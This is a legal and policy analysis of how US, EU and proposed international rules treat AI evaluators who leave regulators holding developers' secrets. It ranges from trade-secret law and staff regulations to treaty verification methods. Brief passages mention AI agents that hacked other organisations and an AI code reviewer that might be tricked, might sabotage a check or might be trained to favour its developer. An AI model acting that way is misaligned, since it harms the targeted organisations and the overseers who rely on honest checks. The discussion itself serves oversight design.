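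Whether a leak is an offence under section 1905 therefore depends partly on its timing. The tester commits an offence if she describes B's training method at her job interview with A while CAISI still employs her, but probably not if she waits until her first day at A. The section also covers only disclosure, so it would not apply if she used the method herself without disclosing it.

B cannot bring a case under the section either, because the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that it gives companies no right to sue.

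The Justice Department's manual points prosecutors to other statutes that apply to anyone. One punishes theft of government property, but the KPMG prosecutions ended because of doubts about whether regulators' information counts as property. Others punish the mishandling of national defence information. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, so those laws could cover some of what a tester learns, but probably not a rival's launch date.

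Congress could close the main gap in section 1905 by adding "or having been", which would extend it to former officials. Adding "use" would cover a tester who applies a company's confidential method without disclosing it.

### Behind the scenes at a developer

Section 207 applies to officials after they leave. Its main rule bars a former official for life from trying to influence the government on someone else's behalf in a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, on which she personally did substantial work. If the matter was merely under her responsibility during her last year of service, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials also face a one-year ban on most attempts to influence their old department for a new employer.

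All three rules concern contact with the government. If the tester negotiated CAISI's agreement with A, she can never represent A before the government in a dispute over that agreement. But she can draft A's letter for a colleague to sign, because federal ethics regulations allow former officials to help behind the scenes. She can also join the team that trains A's next model, where her knowledge of B would be most useful.

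Congress wrote section 207 to stop former officials from exploiting their influence with old colleagues, and the line it draws is sensible for that purpose, but it does little for B. Unlike the one-year ban on bank examiners, the section does not stop an inspector from joining a company she inspected, and it has no equivalent of the British question about access to a competitor's secrets.

The law covers advice given in private in only a few cases. For example, a former senior official may not, for one year after leaving, advise a foreign government with the intent to influence a US government decision. Only other laws could stop the official from explaining to that government how an American model works, since that would not be an attempt to influence a US decision.

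### Stealing secrets for a domestic rival

Departing American inspectors face greater risk than British ones because of the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which covers ordinary commercial theft as well as spying. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains that section 1832 applies to secrets related to products in interstate or foreign commerce, and that the thief must know the theft will injure the owner and benefit somebody else. Section 1831 requires only an intention to benefit a foreign government or one of its instruments.

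B's successful training method would very probably qualify as a trade secret. Its list of failed methods might too, since the definition covers any type of technical information that is valuable because it is secret. CAISI's own testing plan is a weaker candidate, because it is valuable for regulating companies, not for selling anything.

The tester could also break the Act without taking a file, because it protects secrets "whether or how stored" and forbids communicating them without authority. If she describes B's method from memory to her colleagues at A, knowing that this will harm B, she could face up to ten years in prison. The case would be harder if she told nobody and applied the method herself. The Act lists taking, copying and communicating but not simply using, so prosecutors would have to argue that she "appropriated" the method.

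The requirement that theft be knowing protects people who act on half-remembered impressions. If a tester voices doubts about a recipe but has forgotten where those doubts came from, she is not knowingly stealing anything. That seems fair to her, but B still loses its advantage.

The Act also applies to conduct abroad if the offender is American or if someone does part of the crime in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service. US prosecutors might therefore be able to charge an American former AISI tester whom Britain's Official Secrets Act does not cover, if she disclosed a developer's trade secret.

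### Suing a former inspector

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, in force since May 11, 2016, lets the owner of a trade secret sue without waiting for a prosecutor. It covers both disclosure and use, and it can apply to someone who learned the secret in circumstances that created a duty to protect it. An AI evaluator can owe that duty without having signed anything with the owner, although a signed promise would make it much easier to prove.

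B must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Before handing a training method to CAISI, B would therefore be wise to get written terms on who may see the method and what happens to their notes. If B shared its methods freely with several agencies, A's lawyers might argue that the methods were no longer secret.

An amendment from the same year protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. According to notes in the U.S. Code, it replaced an older exception for reporting suspected crimes and other violations to the authorities. A former tester who believed that B had lied to the government could use this protection. It might not cover a tester who thought an official report had left out important evidence, as Brendan Whelan did about Douma, because leaving out evidence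 may not break any law.

If B wins, it can recover its losses or A's gains. But B would much prefer a court order stopping A before it uses the method, and it might ask a judge to bar the tester from the job.

### Inevitable disclosure

The best-known argument for such an order comes from the soft-drink industry. William Redmond ran PepsiCo's California business and knew its pricing, marketing and distribution plans for the coming year. In November 1994 he accepted a job at Quaker, whose Gatorade and Snapple competed with PepsiCo's sports drink and iced teas. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but not a non-compete agreement.

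PepsiCo had no proof that Redmond had given Quaker any of its secrets, but it argued that he could not do his new job without relying on them, even if he meant to keep his word. A federal judge in Illinois barred him from starting the job until May 1995 and from ever disclosing PepsiCo's secrets. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the order. It doubted that Redmond could keep what he knew about PepsiCo separate from his work at Quaker, and it gave weight to his lack of candour with PepsiCo about the Quaker job.

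Lawyers call this the theory of inevitable disclosure, and it closely fits the AI tester's situation. If A asked her to choose next year's training recipes, she would choose knowing which ones failed at B. The judge's order against Redmond worked as a cooling-off period of about five months, long enough for PepsiCo to put much of its annual plan into effect.

California rejects the theory of inevitable disclosure. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Co.* (2002), a state appeals court considered a sales executive who had moved from one lock maker to another. It reasoned that the theory would let an employer impose a ban on competition after the fact, without the employee's agreement. California law voids nearly all such bans even when the employee has agreed to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so B would probably struggle to use the theory to keep the tester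 out of A.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act sets a similar limit nationwide. A judge may not use it to stop someone from taking a job. The judge can put conditions on the job, but they must be based on evidence of threatened misuse "and not merely on the information the person knows". An order under the Act also may not conflict with a state's law against restraints on lawful work. A company can bring a state-law claim alongside the federal one, and courts in some states are more receptive than California's to the argument that worked against Redmond.

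An order keeping the tester off one project for six months would suit her case better than a ban on taking the job. To get it, B would need more than her CV, such as a message in which she offered to describe B's methods. Evidence that she copied files before leaving or lied about her plans would also help B. If she left honestly and simply remembers a great deal, a judge would have little basis for an order, although her memory may be just as useful to A.

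### Proving what someone remembered

Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that a tester passed one of its unusual methods to A, and A's next model then shows signs of that method. If A had a 20% chance of arriving at the method independently, and would certainly have used it after a leak, the probability of a leak rises to about 36%. That is below the usual standard in a civil case, which requires B's account to be more likely than not. Signs of three unrelated methods, each with the same odds, would raise the probability to about 93%. However, if the tester told A only what had failed, A's model would show no sign of the leak, and B would have no evidence to use in the calculation.

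A trade-secret suit can fail if it relies only on inference. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI after eight xAI employees moved there at around the same time, accusing it of luring them away to obtain secrets, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, and xAI amended it. The new version relied on OpenAI's recruitment of Xuechen Li, an engineer whom xAI had separately accused of taking its secrets. Li had given OpenAI a presentation while it was recruiting him, according to The Next Web (2026).

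Lin permanently dismissed the case on June 15. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking a candidate about past work is routine in hiring and does not amount to encouraging theft. Otherwise, she wrote, employers could face liability whenever they asked such questions. xAI also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed something confidential.

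Under the ruling, the hiring company, A, can ask the tester what she worked on at CAISI. If she reveals a secret of B's without labelling it, B must still show that A knew or should have known that it was B's secret. Her government job title should make that a little easier to show, because everyone at A would know that she learned about B's unreleased models through confidential access.

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, rests on more tangible evidence. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) describes a 41-page complaint that names OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Yew Tan, and an engineer, Chang Liu, both formerly of Apple. According to *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI's ongoing legal battle* (Sellers, 2026), Apple alleges that the two got Apple employees who were interviewing at OpenAI to give details of unreleased devices,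 components, manufacturing and suppliers. *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Apple's allegations also include stolen laptops and secret moles.

The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley told Reuters that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is legal in California (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026). The danger for OpenAI, he said, is the claim that employees took confidential documents and that OpenAI is using them. *Apple v. OpenAI*, an analysis by the law firm MBHB, similarly notes that Apple has built its case on identifiable information, not on the general expertise that OpenAI is likely to cite as the source of its knowledge.

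OpenAI (2026) denies having or wanting any of Apple's trade secrets. In August it asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Apple had never properly identified the secrets, according to MacRumors' *Apple Fires Back at OpenAI's Bid to Toss Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). Apple cited a 2025 appeals court decision, *Quintara*, under which a company suing under the federal Act need not describe its secrets in detail before the two sides start exchanging evidence. An AI developer would benefit from the same rule, since it may be reluctant to describe a training method in a suit against the competitor it suspects of using it.

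By mid-October OpenAI had agreed not to use the disputed information and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents quickly and called Apple's worries about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. On October 14 he said he was "highly likely" to bar the use of Apple's information. But he called Apple's request to search every device and repository holding its secrets a "huge ask", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026).

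Hours before that hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation, telling the court that an employee who had come from Apple and later gone back had sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts. Apple replied that it had found no evidence of this. Davila has set the trial for July 19, 2027, a little over a year after Apple sued. Two earlier suits of this kind, Waymo's against Uber and Apple's against the chip startup Rivos, ended in settlements.

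Both companies are arguing over files, messages and devices, which investigators can copy and search. According to 9to5Mac, Apple also told the court that each day without an order let OpenAI "embed their knowledge" of stolen information in its hardware, making the harm harder to undo. With an AI tester, all of the harm could come from knowledge used in this way. Although a judge can order A to delete a document, nobody can check whether a former tester is still thinking about B's results.

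If CAISI kept a log of which files each tester opened, B could at least prove that she knew the method. If A, the hiring company, kept her off related projects and recorded how its own team reached each decision, it could defend itself against an accusation, whether true or false.

### When a foreign government wants the information

Section 1831 carries the heaviest penalty in the table, and prosecutors have used it in an AI case. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential material about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. He pasted text from the files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

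Ding began uploading files in May 2022, and Google took more than a year to find out, although it had far more money for security than any government tester. The uploads left investigators a trail of well over a thousand files or pages to put before a jury. If he had instead memorized what he could of the designs and taken that knowledge to China, prosecuting him would have been far harder.

John Rogers was an adviser on international finance at the Federal Reserve Board until 2021. An indictment announced in January 2025 charged him with conspiring to commit economic espionage and with lying to investigators. Prosecutors alleged that he passed internal economic data and briefing material to Chinese intelligence officers posing as graduate students, under cover of teaching classes, some of them in hotel rooms. They also alleged that a Chinese university paid him about $450,000 as a part-time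 professor in 2023.

Whatever the merits of the case against Rogers, the alleged method would be well suited to approaching an AI tester. A university post or a series of paid seminars would look respectable, and section 207 would not normally forbid either. The questions could begin with her published research and move towards what she saw at CAISI. She might not realise who was asking until she had answered, and she would not be guilty under section 1831 unless she intended to benefit a foreign government.

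AI companies are already preparing for approaches like this to their own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its employees, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Meta's most advanced AI team works in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

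Before its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed in an SEC filing that people using false identities had applied for jobs there. It also warned that foreign states and competitors could pressure employees after they joined. A tester who has worked with five developers might be a more attractive target than an employee of any one of them, and the companies' security teams have no authority over her. If she leaves CAISI for a university or starts a consultancy, she may not have an employer with a security team.

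## The European Union: secrecy duties at the AI Office

A tester who leaves the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, must tell the Commission about any plan to take a university post or start a consultancy in the first two years, even if the work is unpaid, and the Commission can sometimes forbid it. An American tester who leaves CAISI can do either without asking anyone. EU law also lets a company claim damages from the EU itself over a leak, whereas the OPCW's treaty exempts the OPCW from liability.

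### Powers since August 2026

The AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order developers to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web notes that refusing a request for information can lead to a fine by itself. The office can also commission independent evaluations that include access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

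A developer can stop cooperating with the British or American testers if it distrusts them, but it must cooperate with the AI Office as long as it sells in the EU. It therefore depends more on the secrecy duties of the office's staff.

From August 2025, before the new powers began, those staff received information from developers and discussed the developers' risk assessments with them, according to the European Commission's help site for the Act.

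In October 2026 the office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. A full answer about security would have to describe a developer's defences. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

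### Who sees the material

The AI Office handles general-purpose models directly, but other bodies help enforce the AI Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also lets the Commission appoint experts to evaluate models on its behalf. These experts must be independent of AI developers, but the Act sets no waiting period before they can join one.

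The European Union's *Regulation No 31 (EEC), 11 (EAEC)* (1962), which lawmakers have amended many times, sets the rules for the Commission's own staff. It contains the Staff Regulations for permanent officials and a second set of rules that applies most of the same duties to other staff. The table shows the scope of the main duties.

| Person | Main secrecy duties | Duty to report new jobs | EU discipline after leaving |
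|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent official | Article 339 of the EU treaty, Article 78 of the AI Act, Article 17 of the Staff Regulations | For two years | Yes |
| Temporary or contract staff | The same three | For two years | Yes |
| Special adviser, hired part-time for particular expertise | The same three | None | Not provided for |
| Outside expert without an EU staff contract | Article 78 and the expert's own contract | None in the Staff Regulations | No |
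| Employee of a national authority | Article 78 and national law | Depends on national law | No |

A developer might prefer the AI Office to use contract staff rather than outside experts for its most sensitive tests, because outside experts can move to a competitor without telling the Commission.

### Article 339 and Article 78

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids EU staff and members of committees from disclosing professional secrets, "even after their duties have ceased". The ban has no end date and covers professional secrets including information about companies, their business relations and their costs.

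A company does not have to ask for this protection. In *Timex v Council and Commission*, a 1985 case about imported watches, the EU's top court held that an earlier version of the article protected companies' information even without an express request, according to the case summary. If a developer forgets to mark a training document as confidential, anyone who reads it at the AI Office must still keep it secret.

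Article 78 of the AI Act is broader. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* covers the Commission, national authorities and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application" of the Act. It protects trade secrets and source code. It also protects the effective conduct of inspections, so it should cover the AI Office's list of planned tests. This protection does not depend on whether the list is property, the issue on which the KPMG prosecutions failed.

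Article 78 requires people to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law" and sets no penalty of its own, so an outside expert in Lisbon and another in Helsinki could face different consequences for disclosing the same launch date. The article also doesn't expressly mention people whose work for the office has ended, although it would protect very little if their duty ended with the contract. The Commission would be wise to have every outside expert sign a secrecy agreement that continues after the work ends and that the affected developer can enforce.

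Article 78 allows regulators to request only data that is strictly necessary for their work and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises this approach because the Act does not define "strictly necessary" and companies can often obstruct access merely by claiming that something is confidential. Testers never receive the information that developers withhold in this way, so they cannot take it with them when they leave.

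*Article 78* allows the Commission and member countries to share confidential information with foreign regulators under agreements that guarantee adequate protection. If a foreign official who received such information later joined a developer, her own country's rules would govern her departure.

National authorities within the EU pose a similar problem if their governments have a stake in a domestic competitor. In a competition case summarised by Lexploria, the court held that a company could not withhold a document from the Commission on grounds of business secrecy. But it recognised that the company might need protection against national authorities that would receive the document from the Commission, and that it had a right to go to court over this. This suggests that a developer should object before the AI Office passes on its file, because a later ruling cannot undo the disclosure.

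### Permission for a new job

Article 16 of the Staff Regulations requires former staff to act with integrity and discretion when they accept appointments or benefits. If they intend to take up any occupation within two years of leaving, they must inform their old institution on a special form. The institution can forbid the job or attach conditions if two things are true:

- The job is related to the person's work during her last three years of service.
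- It could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests.

The institution has 30 working days to reply when a tester reports a new job, such as one at an AI developer. If it doesn't reply in that time, it is taken to have consented, and she can start.

The second condition refers to the institution's interests, not those of the companies it inspects. If the tester has seen B's unreleased model, the Commission can argue that developers will resist its requests should its staff take developers' secrets to rivals. That argument seems strong, but B has no formal role in the decision. The British rules, by contrast, explicitly include the question of whether an official has seen commercially sensitive information about her new employer's competitors.

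The institution must in principle also ban former senior officials from lobbying its staff for 12 months on matters they were responsible for in their last three years of service. Like the American restrictions on contacting the government, this ban does little for B.

Temporary and contract staff have the same duty to report new jobs as permanent officials. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, confirms in its *Annual information 2024* (2025) that it applies Article 16 to both groups. Special advisers have only the general duty of integrity and discretion.

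### Disclosure, testimony and inventions

Article 17 forbids staff, even after they leave, to disclose information they received in their work unless it is already public. Like Britain's Official Secrets Act, it does not stop them from using the information without disclosing it. The Commission could ban such use as a condition of approving a former tester's job at A, as British departments do.

Under Article 18, if a former official makes an invention related to the EU's work within a year of leaving, the law presumes that it came from her official duties, and it belongs to the EU unless someone proves otherwise. A new method for testing models might qualify. The rule protects the EU's property rather than B's, but lawmakers could adapt it to protect developers' secrets. For a year after the tester left, A would then have to show that it had found a disputed method independently, instead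 of B having to prove what the tester remembered.

Article 19 can make a developer's lawsuit harder because former staff need permission to disclose official information in legal proceedings. If B sued A in a German court, the tester could not testify about what she had seen at the AI Office unless the Commission agreed. The Commission may refuse only if the EU's interests require it and the refusal would not expose her to criminal consequences. She would not need permission to give evidence to the EU's own court on a matter concerning a present or former member of staff.

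The Staff Regulations also give dissenters an outlet of the kind Brendan Whelan wanted at the OPCW. An official who suspects serious misconduct can go directly to the EU's anti-fraud office. After giving that office or her own institution time to act, she can go to the European Ombudsman or the president of the European Parliament, among others. The rules protect her from retaliation if she honestly and reasonably believes what she reports. They refer to "an official", so someone who has left cannot be sure of the same protection.

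### Penalties after departure

Article 86 makes former officials liable to discipline for breaking their duties, whether deliberately or through negligence. The rules for other staff extend this to former temporary and contract employees. Most of the penalties, such as demotion or a delayed pay rise, have no effect on someone who has left. The institution can still issue a written warning or a reprimand, and after three years the person can ask it to delete either from their file.

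The institution can also withhold part of a retirement pension for a fixed period, but only from someone already drawing the pension, and it must leave that person a minimum income. Suppose a tester leaves at 35 and leaks B's training method a year later. She has no pension payments to reduce. If the institution reprimands her then, it cannot cut her pension for the same leak when she retires, because it can impose only one penalty for each case of misconduct.

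Many contract staff would never have an EU pension to lose. Specialists on one common type of contract can work for an institution for at most six years, and a pension ordinarily requires ten years of service. When they leave, they can instead take a severance grant or transfer their pension rights elsewhere. The top basic salary on the contract scale was about €112,000 a year from July 2025, before allowances, so a developer could easily offer enough pay to outweigh a reprimand.

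EU staff keep their immunity for official acts after they leave but, as at the OPCW, this immunity should not cover a later leak at a new employer's office.

Little public information exists on how often the Commission disciplines people for leaks. IDOC, its disciplinary office, opened 75 cases in 2016 and closed 79. The examples it gives include harassment, false declarations and unauthorised outside work, but not leaks by former staff. The European Court of Justice's *Opinion of Mr Advocate General* (1985) concerns an official whom the Commission disciplined after accusing him of breaking Article 17, among other rules, but he still worked there when it accused him.

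### Stanley Adams and the vitamin documents

The best-known claim for damages over a breach of confidence by the Commission came from Stanley Adams, an informant who worked for the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. From 1973 he gave the Commission confidential documents about the company's practices in the vitamin market. During the investigation that followed, Commission officials gave Roche's subsidiaries copies of some of his documents, and Roche used them to identify him. The Swiss authorities arrested and prosecuted him, and Switzerland's highest court dismissed his final appeal in May 1978.

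The Commission gave Adams £25,000 in May 1980 without admitting liability, a payment recorded in Hansard (1984). He then sued for damages. *The price of whistle blowing* (2012), an article critical of the eventual ruling, describes his suit as one of the first such claims against the Commission.

The European Court of Justice ruled partly in Adams's favour in *Stenlijs Džordžs Adamss pret Eiropas Kopienu Komisiju* (1985, cited here in its Latvian translation). It held that the duty of professional secrecy protected an informant who had asked for confidentiality. The Commission had also not made reasonable efforts to warn Adams after learning that Roche was considering a criminal complaint. But the court made the Commission pay only half of his losses, because he had not told officials that the documents could reveal his identity and had gone back to Switzerland without asking about the risk.

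The Commission also argued that Adams had sued too late, since such claims normally expire after five years. The court rejected this argument because he had learned only later how Roche had identified him. That part of the ruling would help a developer that discovered a leak only years after the tester left.

The court gave the two sides nine months to agree on an amount. Seven months later, Adams's lawyers had only recently sent the Commission the details of his losses, according to Hansard (1986).

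### What a developer would have to prove

Under Article 340 of the treaty, the EU must compensate for damage caused by its institutions, or by its staff "in the performance of their duties". Developer B would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects companies like B, an actual loss, and a direct causal link between the breach and the loss.

B's case would be strongest if the leak happened while the tester still worked for the AI Office, for example if she showed B's documents to A's engineers during an inspection. That would closely resemble what happened to Adams. If she instead described B's method at A's headquarters a year later, she would no longer be performing official duties. B would then have to show that the institution itself was at fault, perhaps because it left her accounts open or ignored a warning. Otherwise B would have to sue her or A in a national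 court.

B might also argue that the Commission should have forbidden the job. That argument would be difficult to make because Article 16 gives the Commission discretion and mainly protects the institution's own interests. Article 339 would be a better basis for the claim because it expressly protects information about companies.

Proving the loss could be just as hard. If a leaked recipe saves A €40 million in research, B would still need evidence of its own losses, such as customers who left because A launched sooner, and these may not add up to €40 million. If B proved a loss of €40 million but had carelessly sent the recipe to officials who did not need it, a court that split the blame equally, as in Adams's case, would award €20 million. The Commission could then try to recover the money from the tester, but only for serious misconduct connected with her official duties.

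### The record on new jobs

Each EU institution must publish a yearly list of the cases it has assessed under the lobbying ban. The list covers only former senior officials, as the European Commission's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) shows. A specialist employed on a contract who joined a developer would not appear on it, even if the Commission had attached strict conditions to the move.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has called for greater scrutiny of moves by senior officials because they pose higher risks to the institution. The Ombudsman also accepts that work is a fundamental right, so any restriction must be necessary and proportionate. Seniority is a sensible guide to someone's influence over former colleagues, but it doesn't reliably indicate what she knows about AI models. A junior tester who spent three months with B's unreleased model may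 know far more about it than her director.

The Ombudsman also pointed out that member countries had made the Commission cut permanent posts, so it had hired more contract staff and its workforce had become more mobile. That trend would increase the number of people who leave knowing developers' secrets. Press reports from October 2026 on the AI Office's first enforcement steps do not mention any tester who had left for a developer, but the office had then held its full powers for less than three months.

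## Proposals for an international AI agency and ways to limit what its inspectors know

EU staff rules bind a former Commission official wherever in the EU she settles, but an international AI agency would have no single legal system to enforce its staff rules. Its inspectors would visit developers in countries that distrust one another, and could live anywhere afterwards. No such agency exists yet, and the proposals for one cover what inspectors should see in far more detail than what they may do after they leave.

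### Four proposals

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposed that inspectors interview a developer's staff, audit its documents and perhaps review its code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) described six largely independent ways of checking how countries use large data centres. Three rely on chips or attached devices, and the others on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

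In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt work on AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) then listed 28 ways to check that nobody was doing the research such a treaty would ban.

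| Proposal | What inspectors would see | Main protection for secrets | Rule for inspectors who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Staff, documents, training records, possibly code | Not settled; they name intrusiveness as a limitation | Design of the agency left to future work |
| Baker and colleagues | Ideally, only the results of tests | Computers that both sides help to secure | None in the main text |
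| Scher and colleagues (draft treaty) | All code and data for larger training runs | Supervised and logged access; no data leaves the site | None |
| Scher | Flagged code, or a company's daily work | Automated review that hides proprietary details | None |

The gap exists partly because Baker and colleagues deliberately did not address which organisation should do the checking, and Scher left the agency's design open as a political question. It is harder to excuse in the draft treaty, which sets up an agency and gives it inspectors.

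### What the draft treaty allows

Under the draft, countries would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, a limit that between 50 and 100 models had already passed by mid-2025. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations, a country would have to show the agency all the training code and data before the run started. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The agency could also ask for copies of the model during and after training.

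The country would supervise and log the agency's access to the data, and inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. These rules deal well with copying, but an inspector who had read a developer's complete training code would still leave knowing which methods the developer used.

The agency would also have to give the American and Chinese governments everything it received or produced, without filtering. An American inspector who went home to a government job could therefore tell Washington little that it didn't already have, apart from conversations and impressions. Developers in other countries would face a greater risk, because a French company's training methods, for example, could lawfully reach the governments of its American and Chinese rivals. Under a separate clause, countries would not get access to models they did not train, which should keep the weights out of this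 exchange.

The draft requires inspectors on surprise visits to take "absolute care" of sensitive information, and both the inspected country and the country that requested the visit must approve the team. It does not extend the duty of care past an inspector's last day, impose a waiting period or require inspectors to report new jobs.

The draft is much stricter with researchers than with inspectors. Each country would have to punish people who do banned research, changing its laws if necessary, and the agency could track the jobs of people who used to do such research. An inspector who had spent three years reading training code would know much of what those researchers know, so the simplest fix would be to add former inspectors to both provisions.

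Another clause protects people who in good faith report suspected violations to the agency or to any member government, and cancels contract terms that would stop them. A former inspector who thought the agency had ignored evidence of cheating would therefore have somewhere to report it, which Brendan Whelan felt he lacked at the OPCW. But "any member government" includes her own, and she could give it a rival's methods and call them evidence. Sending such reports to an independent reviewer instead would reduce that risk, although a country that suspected the agency of favouring its rival might not accept the change.

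### A supervised check, step by step

Managed access tries to keep secrets out of inspectors' heads in the first place. Suppose a treaty forbids training on certain laboratory data about viruses, and the agency wants to know whether developer B has complied. A check based on the methods that Baker and colleagues describe could run like this:

1. The agency writes a program that searches for a list of forbidden material and prints either "found" or "not found". B confirms that the program cannot print anything else. It does not see the list, which would help it to cheat.
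2. The agency supplies and guards the computer, so that B cannot rig it. B controls the room around it, including the doors and cables, and can line the walls to block radio signals.
3. B loads its training data onto the computer.
4. The inspector runs the program while B's staff watch. Her screen shows only what both sides have agreed.
5. The program prints its answer. B checks that nothing else leaves the room, and that the inspector isn't carrying a storage device.

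A newer method, confidential computing, moves some of this protection into the chip. Each side encrypts its material so that only an approved program on particular hardware can read it, and the chip signs the result to show that this program produced it. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried the method in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools. Baker and colleagues doubt that existing versions would withstand attack by a determined state. They cite the chipmaker Intel's count of 55 flaws found during 2024 in its own confidential computing technologies and those of its competitor AMD.

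Supervision takes up the developer's time as well as the agency's. Charnock and colleagues warn that such safeguards can tie up a company's staff, and suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation.

Looser forms of access also exist. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends matching the controls to the material, with ordinary access for facts about a company's structure and a monitored clean room with limits on time and queries for technical secrets. It gives the example of Apollo Research, which had rate-limited access to the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models. A limit on queries prevents someone from extracting a model's output in bulk, but it does much less to protect a secret that they need to read only once.

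### What the inspector still learns

Even the strict version reveals some information to the inspector. She knows that B has a new model, and may guess from the timing of the check that a launch is near. The length of the run gives her some indication of how much data B used. If the answer is "found", she also knows that B may have to retrain the model, which would be useful information to a rival planning its own launch.

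An inspector would learn far more if she could choose her own questions. She could ask whether a model has more than 500 billion weights, then whether it has more than 750 billion, and so on, halving the remaining range each time. Ten answers would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width, and twenty would narrow it to about a millionth. The two sides should therefore agree on the check before the visit.

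Baker and colleagues propose that negotiators can adjust how much information goes back to the auditor, from a single yes or no to an unlimited amount. They mention that auditors who see more could be volunteers kept in physical isolation. This might protect a secret during an inspection, but few qualified people would agree to stay isolated until a training method had lost its value.

### What narrow access misses

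The answer "not found" is useless if B loaded the wrong data. To test this, the agency can rerun random segments of the training on its own computer and see whether they lead to the model B declared. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer may be able to fake the records for such a test, so the agency would also need to check for fakes.

A fixed program also finds only what its writers thought to look for. A human inspector can investigate something unexpected, but only if she sees intermediate results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that high-stakes questions may require access to a model's internals, or to training details, source code and logs. These are the materials developers most want to keep from an inspector who may later join a competitor.

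Limiting how many logs an inspector may read makes violations harder to detect. In a hypothetical case, B has logged 1,000 training experiments, five of which broke the rules. An inspector who may open 20 logs at random has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the five. If she may open 400, her chance rises to about 92%, but she will have read two-fifths of B's recent research.

If an inspector had 1,000 logs to check, a computer could read them all and show her only the suspicious ones. Scher puts AI-assisted code review first among the ways of monitoring declared organisations, because it could report that a piece of code uses a banned method without revealing how the rest works. The agency would have to make sure that the review covered all the code, that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer, and that the reviewer was not sabotaging the check.

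Another advantage of AI auditors, Baker and colleagues point out, is that their memory can be wiped, unlike a person's. That would solve the problem of departing inspectors for whatever part of the work AI could do alone. But the best models for the job may come from the companies under inspection. If company A's model reviewed company B's code, B would want proof that no information could get back to A, and the agency would want proof that A had not trained its model to be lenient towards A.

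### Evaluators who stay inside

Some political proposals from late 2026 move away from confining inspectors to a locked room. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He followed it in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for legislation, including outside testing and evaluators inside the companies.

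An evaluator who works alongside a developer's staff every day can follow up an odd result, ask why a team abandoned an experiment, and judge whether a written answer is complete. She also leaves knowing much more about the developer. If a law required every leading company to give evaluators the kind of access that Anthropic has given METR, many more people would have such knowledge. Legislators would have to decide what rules bind those people after they leave, since their contracts might be with private evaluators rather than a government.

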